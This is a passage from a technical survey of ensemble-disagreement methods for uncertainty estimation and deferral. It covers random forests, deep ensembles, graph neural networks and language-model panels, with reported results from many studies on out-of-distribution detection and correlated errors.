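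For medical records, *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) describes more realistic alternatives, which use real patient records and differences from the training data that a hospital could encounter. One test leaves an ethnic group or one gender out of the training data and treats its members as the OOD cases. Another trains on planned hospital admissions and tests on emergency ones, or the reverse. A third rescales one randomly chosen feature, as might happen if a hospital changed its units of measurement.

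### Results under natural shifts

The clearest favourable result under a natural shift comes from weather forecasting. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles of ten boosted models on 123 weather features. The training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and the shifted test cases came from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July.

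The shift reduced accuracy in predicting the type of precipitation from 68.2% to 46.7% and raised the typical error in temperature from 1.5 to 2.4 degrees Celsius. For precipitation, mutual information separated shifted from familiar cases with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 67% for the entropy of the averaged prediction. For temperature, the variance of the models' means had an AUROC of 78%, compared with 66% for the total variance.

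Total uncertainty was again better at finding errors, but only slightly. For precipitation, its best measure scored 58.2 and mutual information scored 57.0 (higher is better). One likely reason for the small gap is that the test mixed familiar and shifted cases. The shifted cases contained more errors, so a score that found them also found many errors. In a system that receives few shifted cases, mutual information would probably fall further behind.

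These were boosted models, and the change in both climate and season was large. Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026), in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, tested the variance across the single trees of a random forest under natural shifts that ranged from mild to severe. The forest used the activity of 2,089 genes and a 128-bit code for a drug's chemical structure to predict how strongly the drug would affect a cancer cell line.

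On new cell lines from the same source, the variance helped identify less accurate predictions. The mean squared error was 0.220 over all predictions, 0.140 over the half with the lowest variance and 0.105 over the lowest tenth. The shift tests applied a forest trained on one collection of drug experiments to other collections, using only drugs that appeared in both the training and test collections and cell lines that the forest had not seen.

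In the mildest test, the new collection differed in its biology and drug experiments, but its gene measurements used the same technology. The models' uncertainty scores detected this shift only weakly, with an AUROC of about 60%. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a threshold that defers 5% of familiar cases would catch only about 10% of the shifted ones. The forest was better at flagging leukaemia samples taken directly from patients and measured in another laboratory. It also detected the strongest shift, in which the measurements of gene activity used a different technology.

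The models made more errors as the shift became more severe, so the scores were weakest where the shift did the least harm. The AUROC of 60% is therefore less worrying than it seems, but a designer would still have to check how many additional errors the mild shift caused.

Iversen and colleagues also made artificial shifts by adding nearly the same amount to every feature or subtracting it. The forest's variance hardly changed until the amount exceeded 0.4, then rose suddenly. They suggest that the trees' fixed thresholds may be the cause. If they also shifted the chemical code, which consists of zeros and ones, it may explain why the variance rose at that point. A tree would separate zeros from ones at 0.5, so a shift of 0.4 leaves every bit on its original side, but a shift of 0.6 can make a tree treat a zero as a one. Gene activity measured with a new technology would not change so uniformly,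 which is another reason to prefer the natural tests.

Results on medical records are less encouraging. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested many uncertainty methods on clinically realistic groups of unfamiliar patients, and almost none detected them convincingly. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) reports that detectors added to an already trained model can do worse than random guessing on medical tables because the model is overconfident. Neither finding is specific to random forests, but a hospital can't assume that good results on weather data or borrowed rows will carry over to its patients.

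Natural shifts can also be too mild to matter much. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models pretrained on many tables, using real shifts in data on credit, voting and childhood lead exposure. Performance fell in every case, but only by 0.003 to 0.060. If a score fails to separate such inputs from familiar ones, it may do little harm, because the model's answers are almost as good on both.

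The opposite mistake is to defer inputs that look unusual but that the model handles well. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) calls these shifts benign and argues that monitors should react to harmful ones instead. The paper evaluates whole batches of inputs rather than single cases, but the distinction also matters for a forest. A lender that opens a branch in a new region could compare the forest's error rate there with its usual rate, then count how many of the additional errors are in deferred applications. If the error rate hasn't changed, a low AUROC for the new region is no reason to reject the disagreement score, and a high one would mostly reflect unnecessary reviews.

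## Using neural networks as the ensemble members

Photographs, scans and text don't fit well into the columns of a table, so systems that handle them usually use neural networks instead of forests. The closest equivalent of a forest is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The formulas for total uncertainty, mutual information and variance are the same as for trees. But networks differ from one another for different reasons than trees do, which changes the inputs they disagree about.

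### Random starts instead of random samples

A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The training algorithm starts from random weights. It takes a small batch of cases, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on that batch, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

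Two neural networks trained on identical data end up different because they start from different weights and receive the cases in a different order. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and each training run arrives at one of them. A tree-growing algorithm given the same data and the same features to choose from finds the same best splits every time, so a forest needs bagging or feature subsampling to produce any disagreement.

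Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. They trained every member on the full dataset because they found that the resampled datasets used in bagging did not help. This is probably because each resampled dataset leaves out more than a third of the training cases, while random initialization already provides the variety that resampling is meant to add. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that complete networks trained separately give the strongest uncertainty estimates but require the most computing resources.

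Some ensembles train their members on different data only because of how their software works. nnU-Net, a popular program for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, uses cross-validation. It divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each on four parts, so that it can test each network on the part left out. Many researchers then reuse the five networks as an ensemble. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, checked 14 studies and found that seven described such networks as a deep ensemble.

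Any two of these five networks share three quarters of their training cases, and each lacks a fifth of the data. They may therefore disagree about a rare disease simply because some saw fewer examples of it. Kirscher and colleagues compared these cross-validation networks with five trained on all the data, using MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina. The two groups produced about equally accurate outlines. The confidence of the full-data networks was off by 16.7 to 18.3 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 19.3 to 19.9 for the cross-validation networks.

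On all three datasets, the full-data networks were slightly better for deciding which scans to defer, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Neither ensemble was consistently better on shifted images, although one of the shifted sets had only four patients. On two datasets, the cross-validation networks' uncertainty was a slightly closer match to where human experts disagreed. The choice of ensemble therefore matters most if the threshold depends on accurate probabilities, as it does in Chow's rule.

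The members of a deep ensemble usually share their data, their architecture (the arrangement of units and layers) and their training objective. Many also start from the same pretrained network. If most photographs of malignant moles in the training data include a ruler, every member can learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Shared errors like this raise the correlation between members and, as in a forest, don't show up in the spread of their predictions.

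### Beyond the edge of the training data

Far outside the training range, a forest repeats the prediction it makes at the edge, but a neural network usually doesn't. Many networks use units that return their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, so far enough from the data it continues along a straight line.

Suppose we train a deep ensemble on the earlier example, with x from 0 to 10 and y = x. Beyond 10, the members' lines have slightly different slopes, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.02. At x = 1,000, their predictions have a standard deviation of about 20, while the forest's spread is still 0.80. A threshold on the ensemble's standard deviation would easily flag this input.

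The spread can still be far smaller than the error. If y levels off at 10 while all the members predict about 1,000, they are wrong by about 990, and an interval based on their standard deviation of 20 would be much too narrow.

Classification removes much of this advantage. A network gives each class a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the differences between the scores into probabilities. Suppose two members both give the highest earner in the lender's table a 50% chance of repaying. For every further 10,000 dollars of income, the score for repayment rises relative to the score for default by 0.5 in one member and by 1 in the other. For someone who earns 100,000 dollars more than the highest earner, the gaps between the two scores are 5 and 10, which give repayment probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995%. The members' raw scores move further apart as income rises, but their probabilities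 become almost identical. Mutual information therefore falls towards zero, as it can in a forest.

### When unfamiliar photographs produce little disagreement

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested disagreement on realistic photographs. They trained five standard ResNet-50 networks to recognise 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then tested them on images from nine other sources, all showing things outside those classes.

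The table shows the share of OOD images a system would answer if its threshold deferred 5% of familiar images. Lower is better.

| Source of OOD images | One network, entropy | Five networks, mutual information | Five networks, average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| Caltech objects | 64% | 79% | 59% |
| Open Images | 71% | 78% | 67% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59% | 90% | 52% |
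| Average of all nine sources | 62% | 79% | 57% |

On iNaturalist, mutual information missed 31 percentage points more of the OOD images than the entropy of a single network did. The AUROC alone understates this problem. Mutual information had an AUROC of 82%, which would correspond to catching about 36% of the OOD images if the scores followed bell curves, but it caught only 10%.

Mutual information fails here because networks can't disagree strongly unless they are individually confident. If a photograph of an unknown plant makes every network spread its probability evenly over all 200 classes, total uncertainty is at its maximum of 7.6 bits, but mutual information is zero. If three of five networks are sure that a familiar photograph shows a wolf and the other two are sure that it shows a husky, mutual information is 0.97 bits. A system that used only mutual information would therefore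 classify the unknown plant while deferring on the familiar photograph.

ImageNet-O was an exception. It consists of images outside the known classes, chosen because a trained network classifies them with confidence. Mutual information detected these images better than the other scores did.

The ensemble was still useful, because averaging the networks' separate entropies worked better than using the entropy of one network. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as an OOD detector. The five detectors make different mistakes, so their average is more reliable. Averaging a better score should then work better still, so they tried energy, which is high when a network's raw outputs are low for all classes. Using one network's energy missed 48% of OOD images on average, and averaging the energy of five networks reduced this to 43%.

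### What disagreement adds to the members' own uncertainty

If disagreement is to be worth measuring, it should reveal something that the members' separate uncertainties do not. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

uncertainty of the ensemble = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members

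Here, the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.5 when two classes split it evenly.

In one study, researchers trained thirteen ensembles of five networks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The shifted test images showed the same classes but came from new collections or had added blur, fog or similar damage. As one would hope, the members disagreed more on shifted images than on unshifted ones.

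Abe and colleagues found that the networks in an ensemble disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones because each network was less certain about the shifted images. When they compared familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty, at every level the variance between members was nearly the same for both groups. Given the average uncertainty, the variance therefore adds little information about whether an image is shifted.

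They also found that one larger network could provide much the same benefit as an ensemble. An ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network had almost the same error on familiar CIFAR-10 images and on a newly collected set. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for many of the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones.

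These results don't cover new classes, because all the shifted images belonged to classes in the networks' training data. Abe and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to random forests, since they suspect the results arise because large networks can fit their training data completely. In a separate test, they found that exact Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible models by how well they fit the data, did give more variance on shifted inputs at the same noise level. The problem may therefore be that a deep ensemble covers too little of the range of possible models.

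### How averaging hides disagreement

A system can also lose the signal by averaging too early. Suppose a team trains several deep ensembles and measures how much their averaged predictions differ, as one can with blocks of trees. Kirsch proves that this measure shrinks to zero as the ensembles grow. The argument has four steps:

1. Each network is a random draw from all the networks that the training procedure could produce from this dataset.
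2. The average prediction of a group of networks is therefore an estimate of the average over all those possible networks.
3. As the groups grow, every group's average approaches this same value.
4. The groups then agree, and the mutual information between them falls to zero, even if the networks inside each group disagree as much as before.

For example, suppose that 12 networks give an applicant a 90% chance of repayment and 12 others give a 10% chance. The average of all 24 is 50%, however we group them. But if we divide them into groups at random and compare only the group averages, most of the disagreement disappears:

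| Networks per group | Number of groups | Average mutual information between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 12 | 0.25 bits |
| 4 | 6 | 0.11 bits |
| 12 | 2 | 0.02 bits |

Kirsch did the same with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, grouping them in seven ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. On OOD photographs of house numbers, the mutual information between groups fell towards zero as the groups grew. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs also fell modestly, but he notes that the drop was enough to cancel the advantage that the best methods have over simple ones, such as using one network's confidence.

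Larger groups also left fewer averages to compare, which could explain part of the drop. A simpler experiment avoids this by always comparing ten groups. Each network learned a curve from only four training points, and the groups contained between 1 and 64 networks. The groups still disagreed less as they grew, even in the gaps between training points. His test with random forests gave the same result, so the effect comes from averaging and isn't specific to neural networks.

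A designer who controls the averaging can easily avoid this loss. The 24 separate predictions contain all the disagreement, so the system should calculate its score from them and use the averages only for its answer.

### Wider networks and old thresholds

Kirsch suspects that large networks do some of this averaging internally. A wide layer adds up the outputs of many units, which may have much the same effect as averaging many smaller networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree more.

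He looked for this effect in his test with handwritten digits and OOD images of clothing, which repeated an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath. Each ensemble had ten simple networks. The narrowest had 64 units in one layer and 32 in the next, and the widest had 128 times as many. In the table, the gap is the average mutual information for clothing minus the average for digits.

| Width | Gap between clothing and digits | AUROC of mutual information |
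|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 82.4% |
| 2 | 0.194 | 83.5% |
| 4 | 0.169 | 84.0% |
| 8 | 0.144 | 84.2% |
| 32 | 0.099 | 84.7% |
| 64 | 0.104 | 84.8% |
| 128 | 0.100 | 84.8% |

The gap nearly halved, yet the ranking improved slightly, which is possible because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score fell by half, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.2 would defer the same inputs that a threshold of 0.4 did before. With an unchanged threshold, the system would defer fewer inputs of both kinds, and nobody could tell why from its accuracy, which hardly changed with width.

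A team that replaces its networks with larger ones should therefore set a new threshold from held-out familiar cases. This works only if disagreement is still generally higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Fellaji and Pennerath found that it was on the digits, but that OOD detection became much worse with wider networks of this kind trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch also tried to recover the missing disagreement from a single wide network. He trained ten masks, each switching off a different part of the network, to differ as much as possible while still classifying the training digits well. The ten partial networks disagreed almost as much as ten complete networks of the same width. This fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, because he trained the masks to differ. Despite their disagreement, the partial networks' combined entropy was worse at detecting the clothing than the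 original network's entropy.

A second method required no training. Many image networks examine separate regions of a picture and average the results. He removed that average and treated each region as an ensemble member, which gave up to 49 predictions from one standard network. On a harder version of the ImageNet test set, rejecting images by the disagreement among these predictions generally gave better accuracy than rejecting them by the original network's entropy. Most of the benefit disappeared after he corrected the network's overconfidence.

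### Networks that learn from graphs

The design of some neural networks makes ensemble members agree. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected objects, such as the atoms in a molecule or the junctions in a road network, and each layer mixes information from neighbouring objects. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

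One task was to fill in missing traffic speeds on a road network. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily, so lower is better:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction and same uncertainty everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

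The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant did, but it was so overconfident that its likelihood was much worse. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at junctions where the speed was known. The Gaussian process, which accounts for distance along the roads, became less certain further from those junctions.

The ensembles did better on the other datasets, but were only slightly better than a single network. In image tests, deep ensembles typically assign about 20% more likelihood to the true outcomes than a single network does. The graph ensembles gained less than 1% in classification and usually about 5% when predicting numbers. On two datasets with a deliberate shift between training and test cases, the gain stayed below 3%, even though the errors grew.

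Vieira and colleagues checked whether the five networks had ended up with the same weights. If so, a network with the average of their weights should work as well as any one of them, but it generally did worse. The networks had different weights but made nearly the same predictions.

They link this agreement to the way graph networks smooth predictions between neighbours. Suppose a junction of unknown speed lies between two junctions where every member predicts the known speed exactly. A member whose prediction at the middle junction differs from the ensemble's average must also have predictions that change more sharply along the two roads leading there. If training favours small changes between neighbours, the members' predictions at the middle junction can differ only slightly.

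Their mathematical bound makes this precise. The energy of a set of predictions is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. If all members fit the known values exactly, then:

total variance between members ≤ (average energy of the members − least energy needed to fit the known values) / λ

λ measures how closely the graph ties the unknown values to the known ones. With one unknown junction between two known ones, λ is 2. If the members have 0.1 more energy than the minimum, the variance at that junction is at most 0.05. With nine unknown junctions in a row, λ falls to about 0.098, and the bound rises to 1.02 for all nine together, an average of 0.11 per junction. The bound therefore allows more disagreement farther from the training data but doesn't guarantee it.

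The main tests measured likelihood and calibration, not how well disagreement ranks OOD inputs. A small spread can still rank inputs usefully, as Kirsch's digits show. A designer using graph networks would have to test the ranking directly and shouldn't expect the size of the spread to indicate the size of the error.

### Pretrained and partly shared networks

A recent benchmark is more favourable to deep ensembles. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty, to compare 23 methods on photographs. The ten ensemble members started from different random weights for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet they started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training.

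The benchmark also included an ensemble that needs less compute because its members share everything except the last layer. One network processes the image, and ten separately trained output layers turn the result into class probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD images, both near ones that resemble the training classes and far ones that don't, such as pictures of textures.

| Test | One network | Ten networks | Ten output layers on one network |
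|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, near | 77.7% | 78.3% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet, far | 77.9% | 82.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 87.2% | 90.1% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 91.2% | 92.8% | 49.8% |

In the ImageNet test, the deep ensemble clearly beat the single network on far out-of-distribution images, but by only 0.6 percentage points on near ones. Near images are more like the inputs a deployed system usually has to catch, such as a tumour type missing from the reference data. The gain on near images was larger in the CIFAR-10 test, perhaps because those ensemble members did not start from the same pretrained weights, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

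With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the ten output layers were no better than guessing at detecting new objects. All of them receive the same processed image, so if the shared network makes a new object look like a familiar one, none of them can tell the two apart. Their remaining differences are mostly training noise. A test on familiar images would not have revealed this failure, because the shared ensemble was slightly better than the single network at ranking its own errors on CIFAR-10.

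These results seem to contradict Xia and Bouganis, who found that mutual information did worse than one network on photographs of the same kind. But the single networks' scores differed much more between the two tests than the ensembles' scores did. Mutual information had an AUROC of 82% on iNaturalist in the 2022 test and 82% on the new benchmark's far images, which came from iNaturalist and a collection of textures. The entropy of one network averaged 89% on those two sources in 2022, compared with 78% for the single network in the new benchmark, which had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of 200. Whether disagreement looks useful can therefore depend on how good the single-network score is, so a designer should compare disagreement with the best single-network score available.

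The choice of disagreement score matters too. Hofman and colleagues applied another score to the same ten trained networks. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities given by any member set the limits. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible for class probabilities within those limits. On ImageNet, the AUROC rose to 80.0% for near out-of-distribution images and 82.8% for far ones. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 91.8% and 95.2%, respectively.

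This score gives more weight than mutual information does to a single network that disagrees with the others. If nine networks give an applicant a 90% chance of repayment and one gives 50%, mutual information is 0.06 bits, but the score based on the limits is 0.53 bits. The score would also react to a single badly trained member. Adding members can widen the limits but never narrow them, so the score needs a separate threshold for each ensemble size.

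Training the ImageNet ensembles took about 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network. The Laplace approximation, a method in the benchmark that needs less compute, estimates how much one trained network's weights could vary without fitting the data much worse. It matched the ensemble on ImageNet, with 78.5% on near images and 82.1% on far ones, but did worse than the ensemble on CIFAR-10.

### Networks and trees on the same tables

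Networks can also replace trees on tabular data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* tested ensembles of boosted trees and ensembles of simple neural networks on 23 tabular datasets whose classes have a natural order, such as credit ratings from "poor" to "excellent". Mixed leaves may explain the boosted trees' uneven OOD detection. Networks have no leaves, but the members of a network ensemble can still agree on an uncertain answer, as they did on ImageNet.

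With ordered classes, mutual information also ignores how far apart the members' answers are. If half the networks are certain of "good" and half of "very good", the score is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if half are certain of "poor" and half of "excellent", though the second disagreement could cost a lender far more. Numbering the five ratings from 1 to 5 and taking the variance of the members' average ratings gives 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second, but this method treats every step between ratings as equally large. Scores designed for ordered classes detected errors significantly better than the standard ones in these tests and were competitive at detecting OOD inputs.

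The training objective can also remove the members' uncertainty before any score is computed. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to deserve any of three neighbouring ratings. An objective that penalises each prediction by its distance from the true rating is lowest, on average, when a network is certain of the middle one. Every member trained this way would learn to predict the middle rating with full confidence, so aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement would both be zero. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for classification, is instead lowest on average when each member gives each of the three ratings a probability of one third.

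## Using language models as the ensemble members

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It usually writes an answer by drawing each fragment at random from its predicted probabilities, so its answers to the same question can differ. A designer can therefore get an ensemble from a single model by asking it the same question several times. The alternatives are to fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, training them further on a smaller dataset, or to ask models from different developers.

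| Members | What varies | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | The random choice of words | All weights, all training data and the prompt |
| Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model | The random seed and sometimes the data used in fine-tuning | The pretrained model and nearly everything it learned |
| Models from different developers | Weights, training methods and some of the training data | Probably much of the public text they learned from |

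Repeated samples from one language model estimate that model's total uncertainty, not its disagreement with other models. If the model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B a probability of 40%, ten samples will contain about six As and four Bs, and more samples only make the estimate more precise. Treating each sample as a separate, fully certain ensemble member makes all of this uncertainty look epistemic, as happens with the pure leaves of fully grown trees.

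Fine-tuned copies of one model can differ only in what they learned during fine-tuning. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a fixed base model), each with a different random seed. It takes one answer from each copy without random sampling, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. A falsehood that the base model learned in pretraining will probably appear in all five answers. Only models from different developers can differ in what they learned in pretraining.

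### What counts as unfamiliar

The lender can compare a new applicant with the table used to train the forest. For most language models, only the developer could make this comparison, because the training text is undisclosed and far too large to search by hand. Even a question written yesterday may paraphrase one that appears many times in that text.

Researchers often avoid the problem by defining "out-of-distribution" relative to the fine-tuning data. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) fine-tunes a model on one set of science questions, then treats two similar sets as a small shift and chemistry and physics questions as a large one. One of the methods it compares had an accuracy of 87% on the original task, 82% and 85% on the two small-shift sets, and 46% and 40% on the two large-shift sets. But the pretrained model had almost certainly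 read a lot of chemistry and physics, so these questions may have been familiar but harder.

Facts that appeared after training are a clearer case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access. Only one correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. They attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the training data. Such a question can look ordinary, and if the ruling overturns an established rule, every model trained on older texts may confidently give the old answer.

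### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% if models picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33.3% for random picks.

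Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. Pairs of more accurate models also did so, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Choosing the best model from each developer may therefore produce an ensemble that makes fewer errors, but its members will share a larger proportion of them.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so the excess agreement doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same text. The cause makes no difference to a deferral rule based on disagreement, because the models agree on the wrong answer either way.

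Newer models show the same pattern on the Colombian test. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Numerical answers let researchers separate shared errors from random ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Each of 15 models answered every problem about 350 times. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that problem and the answer's deviation from that average.

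The deviations were practically independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average errors accounted for 90.6% of the variance in the typical model. If the true answer is 100,000 and a model's answers scatter around 10 million, the average of 30 answers will still be about 100 times too high. In the tests, averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

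Different models also shared much of this error. Single answers from two different models had errors with a correlation of 0.59.

After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared was almost unchanged. Debate therefore removes the disagreement that would have warned of the error, so a system that defers on disagreement should record the members' answers before they see one another's.

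### The effective number of members

The formula for the variance of a forest's average also applies here. It gives the number of independent members whose average would vary as much as the average of N correlated ones:

effective number of members = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 15 models with a correlation of 0.6, close to the value for Fermi problems, the effective number of models is 15 / 9.4, or about 1.6. Adding models barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

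Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models used to judge other models' responses were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

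The formula assumes that all members' errors have the same variance and that every pair is about equally correlated. It also leaves out any average bias across all questions. Kohli checked the equal-correlation assumption with a second method that doesn't need it and got nearly the same result, 2.16.

The correlation also depends on the mix of questions, as Fortuna and Bertalanič explain in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each sample has a 95% chance of being right on an easy question and a 5% chance on a hard one. The samples are independent on any given question, but their correlation over the whole set is 0.81, because one wrong sample suggests that the question is hard. Five samples are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. On a hard question, all five are wrong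 77% of the time, and a rule that defers on disagreement then accepts the wrong answer.

### Why voting accuracy is a poor guide to deferral

A vote can be right despite disagreement, but a deferral rule answers only when the members mostly or entirely agree. Its success depends on how often that agreement is wrong. Neither the accuracy of the vote nor the effective number of members measures this. Here are two invented panels, each with three models answering eight yes-or-no questions:

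| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 0 questions | 2 questions |
| Two right, one wrong | 6 questions | 0 questions |
| One right, two wrong | 0 questions | 6 questions |
| All three wrong | 2 questions | 0 questions |
| Majority vote right | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Unanimous answers right | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The wrong answers are spread evenly over the models, so each model in either panel gets four questions right, and any two models in the same panel are both wrong on two questions. This means that these two models' errors are uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective members for each panel. Voting is much more accurate with panel A. But if the system defers whenever the models disagree, all the answers it gives are wrong with panel A and right with panel B.

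Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all members fail together. All 67 models tested on competition mathematics failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but a designer who relied on the correlations would probably have underestimated it.

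Members can all be wrong and still disagree if there is more than one possible wrong answer. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but they chose the same wrong label on only 29 of these. They were unanimous on 319 items, so 9.1% of their unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all choose the same wrong label.

Disagreement was still a useful signal for this panel. The majority vote was wrong on 280 items. Deferring every item without a unanimous answer would have caught 251 of those errors, but it would have meant deferring 681 items. Some of the errors are debatable, because the "correct" label was the majority choice of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

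In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. A system that answered only when all 15 agreed would therefore have answered 95 to 100 of the 305 questions and got at most 5% of those wrong. It would have passed about two thirds of the questions to a lawyer.

### Tests of answering only when the members agree

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this rule with four models from different developers. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied medical questions using eight samples from one small model. The table shows the results when the system answers only if all members agree. The coverage for GPQA and MMLU-Pro follows from Liu's error rates.

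| Questions | Members | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Unanimously wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Four models | 85% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Four models | 13% | 23% | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Four models | 48% | 30% | 14% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Eight samples | 59% | 13% | 8% |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | Eight samples | 29% | 79% | 23% |

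The rule works very well on MATH-500, probably because a math problem has many possible wrong answers, and models that make different mistakes rarely reach the same one. Models are more likely to share a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong options.

Requiring unanimity is already the strictest voting rule, so no other vote threshold can lower these error rates. If a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, Chow's rule would mean declining even the unanimous answers on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unless another score could identify the reliable ones.

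The GPQA figure is based on only six errors in 26 unanimous answers. Liu inspected all six and found that two were correct answers in a different format, which lowers the error rate to 15%. The other four came from habits the models share. In one, all four models gave a chemical energy per mole, while the expected answer was per gram.

The two medical tests show how badly a deferral rule can transfer. A designer who checked the rule on MedQA would expect about one in eight unanimous answers to be wrong. On MedXpertQA, with the same model and rule, the deferral rate rose from 41% to 71%, which operators would notice, but nearly four in five unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models would probably make fewer errors on both tests, but a designer would still have to measure how many of those errors are unanimous.

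A system can also use disagreement to decide when to consult more models. Liu first asked two models and consulted the other two only if the first two disagreed, so the method cannot catch an error that the first two share. On MATH-500, it matched the full panel's 95.6% accuracy with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem instead of four. On GPQA and a set of harder mathematics problems, the first two models disagreed 60% to 70% of the time, so it avoided fewer calls.

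Members with less correlated errors don't always give a better warning. In Liu's tests, the average error correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On one set of 30 problems, agreement among repeated samples separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among a mixed panel of models, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC, although the mixed panel answered more problems correctly. The set is small, but the result supports testing the deferral score directly.

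Several other experiments support using disagreement on familiar kinds of questions:

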